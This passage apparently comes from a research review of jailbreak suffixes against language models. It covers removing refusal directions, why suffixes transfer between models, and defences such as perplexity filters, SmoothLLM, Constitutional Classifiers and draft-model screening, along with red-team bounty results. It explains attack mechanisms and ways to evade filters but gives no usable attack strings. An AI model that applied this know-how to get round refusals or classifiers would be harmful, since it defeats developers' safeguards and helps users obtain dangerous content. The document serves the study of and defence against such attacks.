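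To test this, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that started with between 1 and 16 different first tokens, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the questions. Copies with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals less. The result comes from one small model, and Labunets did not test adversarial suffixes or the removal of several directions.

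Training can also stop refusal from depending on the usual direction. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained eight models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference between their means, while preserving the models' original refusals and ordinary answers. Of the seven defences compared, this one had the best average score across the eight models on a measure that combined resistance to attack with the quality of replies. The models could still refuse after an attacker estimated the usual direction and removed it, so their refusals must have relied on other structure. The attacks edited the model's weights or wrote the opening of its reply. A suffix that crowds out the request might still work, since all the models' refusals depend on information from the request.

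### Model size and the limits of a single direction

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compares refusal in four sizes of Qwen 3, a family of models that reason in writing before they answer. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models answered after Winninger removed either the ordinary refusal direction or one to five directions found by a newer method.

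| Model size | Unmodified | Ordinary direction | One new direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| 4 billion | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| 14 billion | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction was enough to overcome most refusals in the smallest model but not in the two largest. In the 14-billion-parameter model, even five directions left most refusals in place. This resembles the backup case in the invented example, where an attacker must defeat several signals together.

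Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Removing the ordinary direction from Qwen 2.5, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model that does not reason before answering, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1% to 65%. In the 2024 study, the 72-billion-parameter model from the first Qwen generation gave harmful answers to 78% of requests after the same change. The studies used different requests and judges, but these gaps are large enough to suggest that newer training or written reasoning matters more than size.

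The additional directions in Qwen 3 are also hard to interpret. When Winninger added them one at a time to the 8-billion-parameter model, only the main direction reliably caused refusal. The second sometimes did but soon produced nonsense, and the others had little or no effect. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on the 8-billion and 14-billion models, so general damage doesn't explain the results there. But in the smallest model, removing random directions alone raised the rate from 22% to 45%. Winninger also warns that changing the judge's instructions can change its scores.

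### Counting strings, routes and behaviours

The number of vulnerabilities differs greatly depending on whether we count the suffixes that work, the internal mechanisms by which they work, or the behaviours they disable.

If GCG keeps finding new suffixes for a model, then very many strings work on it. As with image perturbations, the number of working strings is a poor guide to how many weaknesses the model has.

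Suffixes may use only a few internal routes. For GCG suffixes on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the knockout test points to one main route through the closing template tokens. The evidence for other models is limited to a single suffix on Qwen 1.8B and the effect of suppression on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. About 40% of the original success rate survived suppression on Llama 3.1, compared with 16% on Gemma 2, so some suffixes may use another route, or the suppression may have been too weak. The suffixes may also agree partly because every GCG search rewarded the same kind of opening in the model's reply. Larger Qwen 3 models appear to require the removal of several directions, but we can't yet infer how many routes suffixes use there, because no comparable test of suffixes covers a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

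At the level of behaviour, suffixes seem mainly to disable one step, from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. The features shared across seven categories of harm support this for models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, although that evidence comes mostly from readable suffixes and disguised requests. If the model usually still recognises the harmful request, a developer could try to stop an attack by detecting the request inside the model, even when the suffix has prevented a refusal.

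## Why would different models share the same weakness?

A suffix could carry over from one model to another for at least four reasons. Developers may train one model on another's replies, so that it learns to respond in similar ways. Different models may learn from much the same internet text. Developers may train models to refuse in much the same way. Models may also come to represent language similarly simply because they are all good at predicting it. These causes overlap, but which ones are at work affects how easily the weakness can be fixed, since a developer can change how a model learns to refuse more easily than how it represents language.

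### Models trained on other models' replies

In 2023, Zou and colleagues suggested that a model may share another's weakness because it was trained on the other's outputs. Their suffixes worked especially well on GPT-3.5, and Vicuna, one of the models they used to find the suffixes, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. If Vicuna is a rough copy of GPT-3.5, a suffix that works on Vicuna is already close to one that works on GPT-3.5.

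This account fits the finding that suffixes made only with Vicuna worked much better on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than on Claude 1. But those suffixes also worked fairly often on PaLM 2, where the test was more lenient, and adding Guanaco to the search produced a suffix that often worked on Claude 1. Vicuna had not been trained to copy either model's replies. The commercial models also differed in their refusal training, their training data and possibly their filters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of copying.

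### Similarity among 20 open models

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tests the broader idea that jailbreaks transfer between models with similar internal representations. The researchers used 20 models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and scored the replies with the StrongREJECT judge. They sampled ten replies per prompt because a single reply may be unrepresentative. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

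They measured similarity on harmless prompts, by checking whether two models place the same prompts close together. For prompt i, let N_A(i) be the k other prompts whose activations lie nearest to it in model A, and let N_B(i) be the same for model B. Over n prompts, the similarity is

S(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| ÷ k,

the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. In the invented example below, each activation is a single number and k is 1.

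| Prompt | Activation in A | Activation in B | Activation in C | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Nearest in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | Soup | Soup | Soup |
| Soup recipe | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | Bread | Trains | Bread |
| Train times | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | Hotel | Soup | Hotel |
| Hotel booking | 6.5 | 6 | 0 | Trains | Trains | Trains |

Two of the four prompts have the same nearest neighbour in models A and B, so the models' similarity is 0.5. Models A and C have a similarity of 1, even though C's numbers are A's in reverse, because the measure compares how each model arranges prompts relative to one another and ignores the coordinates. Among the real models, similarity was rarely above 0.5.

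For each of the 380 ordered pairs, the researchers then used the AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. The AUROC is the probability that a jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, while dissimilar pairs varied widely. Similarity therefore looks sufficient for transfer but not necessary. A high AUROC doesn't mean that transfer is frequent, though. It will be close to 1 even if only 1% of prompts break the target, as long as those prompts did best on the source.

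The correlation can't show that similar representations are the cause. Two Llama models probably represent prompts similarly, but they also share a developer, much of their training data and a style of refusal training. The result is also limited evidence about suffixes, because only two of the 33 strategies are ready-made GCG suffixes and most are role-plays, persuasive prose, encodings and formatting tricks. Persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. The researchers' explanation is that natural language draws on representations the models share, whereas ciphers depend on each model's quirks. It isn't clear whether an unreadable suffix would behave more like a persona prompt or a cipher. The study also included no closed models.

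### Making two models more alike

To go beyond correlation, the researchers used distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the replies of another (the teacher). The student served as the source model and the teacher as the target. The researchers used only the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safeguards.

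In all three pairs of models, similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. It increased from 0.28 to 0.42 when a Gemma 2 model taught the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distilling one Llama 3 model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, perhaps because models in the same family already have much in common.

Transfer rose as well. For the fixed jailbreaks, the researchers took the prompts that worked strongly on the student and measured how many also broke the teacher. For example, if 40 prompts work strongly on the student before distillation and 16 of them break the teacher, the transfer rate is 40%. If a different 40 work afterwards and 24 of those break the teacher, the rate is 60%. Success on the student has become a better predictor of success on the teacher. The teacher's replies to these prompts can't account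 for the increase, because the teacher didn't change during the experiment.

The second test is more relevant here because it used GCG. Suffixes found on the distilled students transferred to the teachers better than those found on the original students. The comparison used the best version of the student from each training run, which may exaggerate the gain.

These results support the 2023 conjecture about Vicuna, since training on another model's replies did make attacks transfer better. The student never saw the teacher's refusals, so copying them isn't necessary for this effect. But distillation trains a student to give the same outputs as the teacher, and similar representations may only be a by-product. The experiment used only three pairs, each trained once with the same settings, so we can't tell from it whether similar outputs or similar representations matter for transfer.

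### The same behaviour with different internals

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* argues that attacks on text depend on a network's behaviour. In its example, one network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input, such as adding a suffix, therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

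By contrast, adding a vector δ directly to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second network is typically about 1% as large as on the first, and is equally likely to be in either direction.

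The experiments mostly follow this pattern. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Universal perturbations added to the images transferred well between classifiers, while perturbations added to the networks' inner layers mostly did not. For language models, the researchers replaced the suffix with 80 vectors inserted directly into the model. These attacks also failed to transfer to most other models, except where two models' representations were closely aligned.

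They then returned to ordinary text, making GCG suffixes on pairs of models that accept both text and images and testing them on 14 others without giving any of them an image. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the target. Transfer seemed somewhat stronger when the target was built on the same language model as the source, but sharing an image component made little or no difference.

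This account may also explain why adversarial images fail to transfer between chat models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) argues that each model converts images into activations in its own way, so an image acts like a change to the model's representation, whereas text reaches every model in a common form. That form is only approximately the same across models, because models from different developers often split the same string into different tokens.

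The two papers seem to disagree about whether representations matter because they mean different things by similar representations. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so two networks related by a rotation would score 1 on the nearest-neighbour measure, even though an attack vector copied from one to the other would usually fail. Models can therefore organise language in much the same way while using unrelated coordinates. A suffix can exploit what they have in common because each model processes it through its own computation.

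### What successful suffixes have in common

If suffixes exploit something that models share, the same internal changes should predict success in each model. Ball and colleagues tested this with three quantities based on the refusal direction r. Let a be the activation at the end of the request alone, and let a′ be the activation when the suffix follows the request.

- Refusal connectivity is a · r, or how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
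- Suffix push is a · r − a′ · r, or how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to r, or how far the suffix moves the activation sideways.

If r is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (3, 1) to (0.5, 2), the connectivity is 3, the push is 2.5, and the sideways shift is 1.

Ball and colleagues used 100 requests and made 100 suffixes for each, on each of four models. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 trials per model. A language model judged the replies, and a person who checked 2,000 of its judgments agreed with 98.65% of them. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success change with each quantity, allowing for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were. They released the study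 as a preprint in 2025 and published it in a journal in June 2026.

In the table, a coefficient of 1 means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. "Joint" coefficients come from a regression with all three quantities, and "n.s." marks results that are not statistically significant.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Vicuna (13B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
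|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Refusal connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the joint factors | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

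Suffix push is the most consistent predictor. In the joint regression, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 37 on Llama 2. The sideways shift has a smaller effect, and its direction varies between models.

Connectivity on its own predicts success only for Vicuna, but it also matters for Qwen and Llama 2 once the regression includes push. This makes sense if the outcome depends on where the activation ends up, because a request that starts nearer to refusal will also end nearer to refusal after an equal push.

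A suffix made for one request was slightly more likely to work on another with a similar meaning, but similarity explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether suffixes worked on other requests. A suffix found with a request about fraud can therefore work on requests that don't resemble fraud, as one would expect if suffixes act mainly on refusal itself.

The researchers also tried to change these quantities. They had Vicuna reword the requests, and found that versions closer to the refusal direction tended to be harder to attack. The correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so the change in closeness explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. When they rewarded the GCG search for greater push on Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. Rewarding a sideways shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% in a much smaller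 test. In both cases, too large a reward lowered the success rate. These experiments are modest evidence that push helps cause success.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on one model. In a test of transfer between models, suffixes from Llama 3.2 showed much the same pattern on Qwen as Qwen's own suffixes. This helps explain which suffixes succeed on the target model, but not why a string chosen for its effect on Llama should also push Qwen away from refusal. Explaining that would require comparing how the same suffix pushes each model.

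### Mapping refusal between architectures

Models may have corresponding refusal directions even when their designs differ. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this with Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. It carries information forward in a memory that it updates with each token, instead of using attention heads.

The researchers ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through Falcon-Mamba and an attention-based model, either Llama 3.1 or Mistral. They put both sets of activations on a common scale and found the rotation that best matched one set to the other. They used this rotation to map the attention-based model's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, then removed the mapped direction there. As a control, they mapped a random direction the same way, subtracted any overlap with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and removed the remaining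 direction from the model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered. It also covers two other designs, RWKV-6, which works without attention like Falcon-Mamba, and Zamba2, which is a hybrid.

| Target and source | Unmodified | Mapped refusal direction removed | Mapped random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, from Llama 3.1 | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
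| Falcon-Mamba, from Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, from Llama 3.1 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 (state-space part), from Llama 3.1 | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 (attention part), from Llama 3.1 | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing the mapped direction worked about as well as removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, which gave 41.5%. The random control rules out that removing an arbitrary direction has the same effect. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where removing even a random direction had a large effect, and inconclusive for the attention part of Zamba2.

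The removal test alone doesn't justify Bosco and Srinivasan's conclusion that the models share one representation of refusal. They reason that a rotation preserves the shape of a space, but a rotation can also turn any single direction into any other, and they fitted this one on prompts that differed mainly in whether they were harmful. The mapped direction ended up almost identical to Falcon-Mamba's own (cosine similarity 0.998), so removing it was bound to have a similar effect.

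A second test is more convincing. The researchers fitted the rotation on seven categories of harm, used it to carry a detector of harmful requests over to Falcon-Mamba, and tested the detector on an eighth category. It did well on the categories where Falcon-Mamba's own detector did well, and less well on the others. In the hardest category, their AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.78. When the researchers matched activations from different prompts, the carried-over detector did no better than chance. The models therefore seem to share more than one direction.

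This design can rule out attention as the source of the similarity, but it can't separate the effects of shared training data from those of similar refusal training, because the models probably have both. It also tests edits to activations rather than suffixes, so it doesn't show that a suffix found on Llama would work on Falcon-Mamba.

### Flawed representations or similar refusal training?

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* concludes that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in models' representations, not merely because safety training fails to cover unfamiliar inputs. This fits the hypothesis Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, that models converge on similar representations despite different designs and training. If they do, shared weaknesses could persist even if developers stopped copying one another. But the convergence is far from complete if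 similarity between models is rarely above 0.5.

The transfer failures that Meade and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with this conclusion. Suffixes didn't transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2, which presumably have similar representations, training data and refusal training. The 20-model comparison included neither model, and its results come mostly from readable jailbreaks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, similarity alone doesn't seem to guarantee that a suffix will transfer.

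Refusal training may determine whether a suffix can exploit a shared weakness. Suppose a suffix lowers the activation along the refusal direction by 2 in two models, and each model refuses whenever that activation is above 1.5. If a request starts at 3 in the first model and 4 in the second, it ends at 1 and 2, so only the first model answers. A transfer test would then detect the weakness in only one model, even though both have it. This would explain why suffixes from Llama 3.2 transfer to Qwen more easily than suffixes from Qwen transfer to Llama 3.2, although no one has tested this explanation directly.

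The role of common training data is the least certain. Attacks transferred between image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, so the same data, design and task are together enough for transfer. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a related explanation based on overlapping subspaces, and Ilyas and colleagues proposed one based on patterns in the data. A clean test for language models would be to train several on text that doesn't overlap and then teach them all to refuse in the same way. None of these studies did that, perhaps because it would be very expensive.

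The distillation result suggests that an attacker can make a better source model from a commercial model's harmless answers. The developer can't prevent this by making the model refuse more often, because the attacker never needs to ask it anything harmful. The researchers therefore recommend adding classifiers outside the model, which developers can inspect and update separately.

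## Do filters that catch known suffixes also catch new ones?

Filters can test part of the repair reading, even though they sit outside the model and leave its weaknesses in place. If a filter built from known attacks also stops unfamiliar ones, the attacks must share something that a defender can recognise. The earliest filters relied on the fact that GCG suffixes look like gibberish and often stop working after small edits. Later filters look for the strategy behind a prompt or for harmful content in the reply.

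### Improbable text

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

which equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is about 3.2, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens each time. If four tokens of gibberish have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.001, their perplexity is about 1,800. A prompt that joins the two, with the same probabilities, has a perplexity of only about 75, because the ordinary words bring down the average. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and flagging the whole prompt if any stretch scores too high.

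In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on GCG suffixes with five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so that every request would pass without a suffix. With suffixes added, the simple filter missed 1% of the prompts on ChatGLM-6B and none on the other four models. The windowed filter, which scored ten tokens at a time, missed none on all five.

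On average, the simple filter also wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter about 9%, with a rate of 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that blocks every prompt it flags, but thought a developer could send flagged prompts for a further check instead.

This filter catches new GCG suffixes as easily as old ones because its threshold comes from ordinary requests, not a list of known suffixes. But that is weak evidence for the repair reading. The suffixes look improbable because the search rewards only an affirmative opening, not fluency. The filter therefore detects a by-product of the search method, which may be unrelated to the weakness inside the model.

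### Fragile text

A suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens, so a defender can also try to break it by changing the prompt. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Suffix | Suffix, after paraphrasing | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
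| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It made little difference for Alpaca, which answered almost every request anyway. It also worsened the models' answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15% on a standard comparison, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it.

A milder change keeps the text but randomly splits some of its tokens into smaller pieces. On Vicuna, this reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% but raised the rate for plain requests from 6% to 11%. Refusal training seems to work less well on text split in unusual ways.

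SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. Suppose a suffix has a 30% chance of working on each altered copy, independently of the others, and the defence follows the majority. The attack then succeeds 16% of the time with five copies and 8% with 11, but using 11 copies means running the model 11 times.

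In 2023, GCG had great difficulty finding suffixes that were both fluent and effective. Jain and colleagues therefore suggested that simple filters might be more useful for text than they had been for images, at least until someone developed a better search. Attackers later got past these early defences with fluent prompts and with searches that took the defence into account.

### Learning a kind of attack from one example

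A developer who discovers a new jailbreak could train a filter on it before many people copy it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a filter generalises from one successful example of each kind of attack. None of the six kinds it tested relies on a GCG suffix. One hid the request in a cipher, another placed it inside a writing or coding task, and a third approached it gradually over several messages. A fourth filled the prompt with examples of compliance, a fifth asked the model to add a warning instead of refusing, and the last used a second model to rewrite the prompt until it worked.

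For each kind of attack, a language model made 1,000 attempts to imitate the example with other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screened prompts for three chat models, including GPT-4o, on these imitations and harmless prompts. They then tested it on new prompts of the same kinds and on variants it had not seen, such as requests in Morse code for a filter trained on a Caesar cipher.

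The retrained filter cut the success rate by 99.6% on the kinds of attack it was trained on and by 93.6% on the variants. Across both tests, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers trained the filter only on copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

They also had a language model write text patterns that matched the known attacks. With one example of each kind of attack, these patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on variants than the retrained filter. This suggests that a filter generalises better when it learns something about the strategy than when it matches particular strings.

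The results have several limits. Some imitations were poor, and one imitation of a cipher attack decoded to a harmless question about keeping network access secure. The test requests were a random sample from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, so some would have closely resembled requests used in training. Retraining raised refusals of harmless prompts only slightly, but the researchers suspected this was partly because retraining also fitted the filter to the collection of prompts used for the test.

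More importantly, Peng and colleagues tested only variants of the kinds of attack the filter had already seen. They warn that attackers who know how the filter learns might design prompts to exploit it. Rapid response also requires the developer to notice an attack before it does serious harm. The study is good evidence that one repair can cover many related prompts, but it doesn't show how many unrelated kinds of attack remain to be found.

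### Filtering by subject

Another approach starts from the content a developer wants to block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took this approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, writing a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden topics. A constitution about chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

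A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers on both kinds of topic. The researchers translated and reworded this material, rewrote some of it in the form of known jailbreaks, and had a language model generate more attacks. They used the results to train one classifier for the user's prompts and another for Claude's replies. At each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if that estimate gets too high.

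The output classifier could work against any suffix, whether or not it is readable and however it affects the model's internal signals, because a suffix is useful to an attacker only if the model goes on to write a harmful answer. The classifier detects the harmful answer that successful attacks on a subject all aim for, rather than a shared weakness in the model. Its success would therefore show that one defence can stop many attacks, but not that the attacks work in the same way.

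Sharma and colleagues use "universal jailbreak" to mean a prompting strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in one field, such as chemical weapons. This differs from universality as defined for suffixes. The strategy could be a fixed string, a role-play, a code or a long conversation that the attacker adapts to each question. A strategy that works only on questions about chemistry could qualify, while a GCG suffix that works on 90% of varied requests might not if the answers are vague.

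They chose this definition because a complex scientific process involves many steps, and a person without expertise may need help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. This calculation overstates the protection if attackers can find the missing steps elsewhere.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

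Sharma and colleagues then offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and told them how the system worked. They estimate participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

The task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten, even when answers needed only half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions by that standard. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

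Some of these partial successes came from weaknesses in the scoring. Participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or obtained very long answers that earned points for general technical information. However, answers needed only half the usual detail to qualify for payment, so participants had little reason to look for stronger attacks. The test also provides little evidence about gradient-based searches against the classifiers themselves, since participants could only send prompts and read replies.

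The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. An improved version, trained for chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but it increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested this version on 5,681 attacks that used methods it had not been trained on. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for Claude alone.

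These attacks are better evidence of generalisation than the variants in *Rapid Response* because some were entirely new. But the people in the reward programme attacked the prototype, not the improved version. The first study therefore showed that the prototype strongly resisted human attackers and that the improved version had only minor drawbacks, but it did not show both in the same system.

### What a second round found

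A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had broken a system of the older design in further testing. They disguised harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful on its own. The disguises also made the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, one such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues took this difference as a warning that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

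Their main fix was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. They then added a first stage that uses less compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. The table shows how often red-teamers, people hired or rewarded to attack a system, found an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the usual detail.

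| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Attacks per million attempts | Cost relative to older design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the older design got the model to answer all eight questions, and red-teamers reported needing 27 hours on average to find one. Only one such attack was found against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Participants in the reward programme found none against the two-stage version, but outside experts succeeded with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

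Nobody found an attack that got the final version to answer all eight questions, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. But the counts are too small to establish that this version is safer than the earlier ones. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious attacks on average. If attacks turn up independently, there would still be one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage version's rate, there would be one or none about half the time.

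There is stronger evidence on how many queries the filter flags and how much computation it uses. In a month of trials on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is much smaller. The reduction in computation is clearer, at more than 96% relative to the older design.

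The two-stage version had already achieved most of that saving. The final version costs about an eighth as much again, with a linear probe as its first stage. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations that Claude produces anyway while writing its reply, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores as

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

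In tests on past attacks, the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the combination missed fewer attacks than either did alone. One reason a probe can help may be that an attack that prevents refusal still leaves evidence of harm in the activations. As described earlier, Llama 3.1 represented disguised requests as harmful even while answering them. The probe reads the activations without changing them, unlike a repair to the model itself.

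### Government tests in 2026

New attacks have appeared since the Anthropic study. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its red team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's then-newest chatbot in only about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

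How long an attack takes depends heavily on the subject. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort companies put into their defences.

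If strong filters cover only the subjects that a company considers most dangerous, the same suffix might fail on a question about pathogens and succeed on one about fraud. The filter would make the suffix less universal without repairing the weakness that makes it work. Experts keep finding new strategies even against strong filters, so catching known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against every new one, but it does seem to make a successful attack take much longer to find.

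### Using small models as an alarm

Transfer can also help a defender. If an attack on a large model also works on a small one, the defender can test the prompt on the small model first, which takes little compute. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, from May 2026, proposes having a very small "draft model" write 20 replies before the large model receives the prompt. The system blocks the prompt if Llama Guard 2 judges more than 15% of the replies (at least four of the 20) unsafe.

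The system can block an attack even if it doesn't work on the small model every time. If each draft had an independent 30% chance of being unsafe, the system would block the attack about 89% of the time. If a harmless prompt had a 1% chance of producing an unsafe draft, the system would block it only about once in 24,000 times. But if an attack produced unsafe drafts 10% of the time, the chance of catching it would fall to 13%.

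The researchers made attacks on three large open models and tested these attacks with draft models of about 125 million and 135 million parameters. The smaller draft model reduced the share of missed GCG attacks by an average of 57% compared with having Llama Guard 2 check the prompt alone. The system passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone. A perplexity filter missed fewer attacks in some cases but passed only 88% of harmless prompts.

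A filter that waits for the large model's reply has more information, but it can be slow. In these tests, it took up to 334 seconds to reject an attack, while screening with draft models took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds. Screening with the smaller draft model also missed 17% fewer attacks on average, but the standard deviation was 45 percentage points, so it must have missed more in some cases.

Draft models helped much less against AutoDAN, a method that makes readable jailbreaks through repeated small changes. They reduced the share of missed attacks by only about 8%, probably because the attacks transferred poorly. GCG attacks succeeded on some small models up to 88% of the time, but AutoDAN's success rate never exceeded 53% and was mostly below 20%.

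Even the GCG result may not depend entirely on transfer. The model, OPT-125M, has no refusal training, so it might respond harmfully to the request even without a suffix. The researchers compared the attacks with harmless prompts, so the results can't show whether the suffix or the request caused the harmful output. Testing the same harmful requests without a suffix would show how much the suffix contributed.

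An attacker who knows about the screening could look for a prompt that works on the large model but produces safe drafts. The researchers argue that this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, but they did not test it. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes can fail to transfer between models, which suggests that many may already get past the screening this way without the attacker trying.

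Repairing the large model could also make this defence less effective. Draft models can help detect only attacks that affect them too. If a developer removed the weaknesses that the large model shares with small ones, the remaining attacks would be those that transfer poorly, which this defence is least likely to catch.

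## Can retraining remove the weakness that suffixes use?

Retraining is a more direct test than filtering of whether the weakness can be repaired, because it changes the model itself. In 2016, retraining an image network on universal perturbations barely hindered an attacker who searched for new ones. Some retraining methods for chat models have worked much better against newly generated GCG suffixes, but most of these methods have been less effective against other kinds of attack.

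### Training against a moving attack

Adversarial training treats the attack and the defence as one problem. Let θ be the model's weights, x a request and s a suffix, and let ℓ(θ, x, s) be a number that is large when the model complies. The developer looks for weights that achieve

min_θ E_x [ max_s ℓ(θ, x, s) ].

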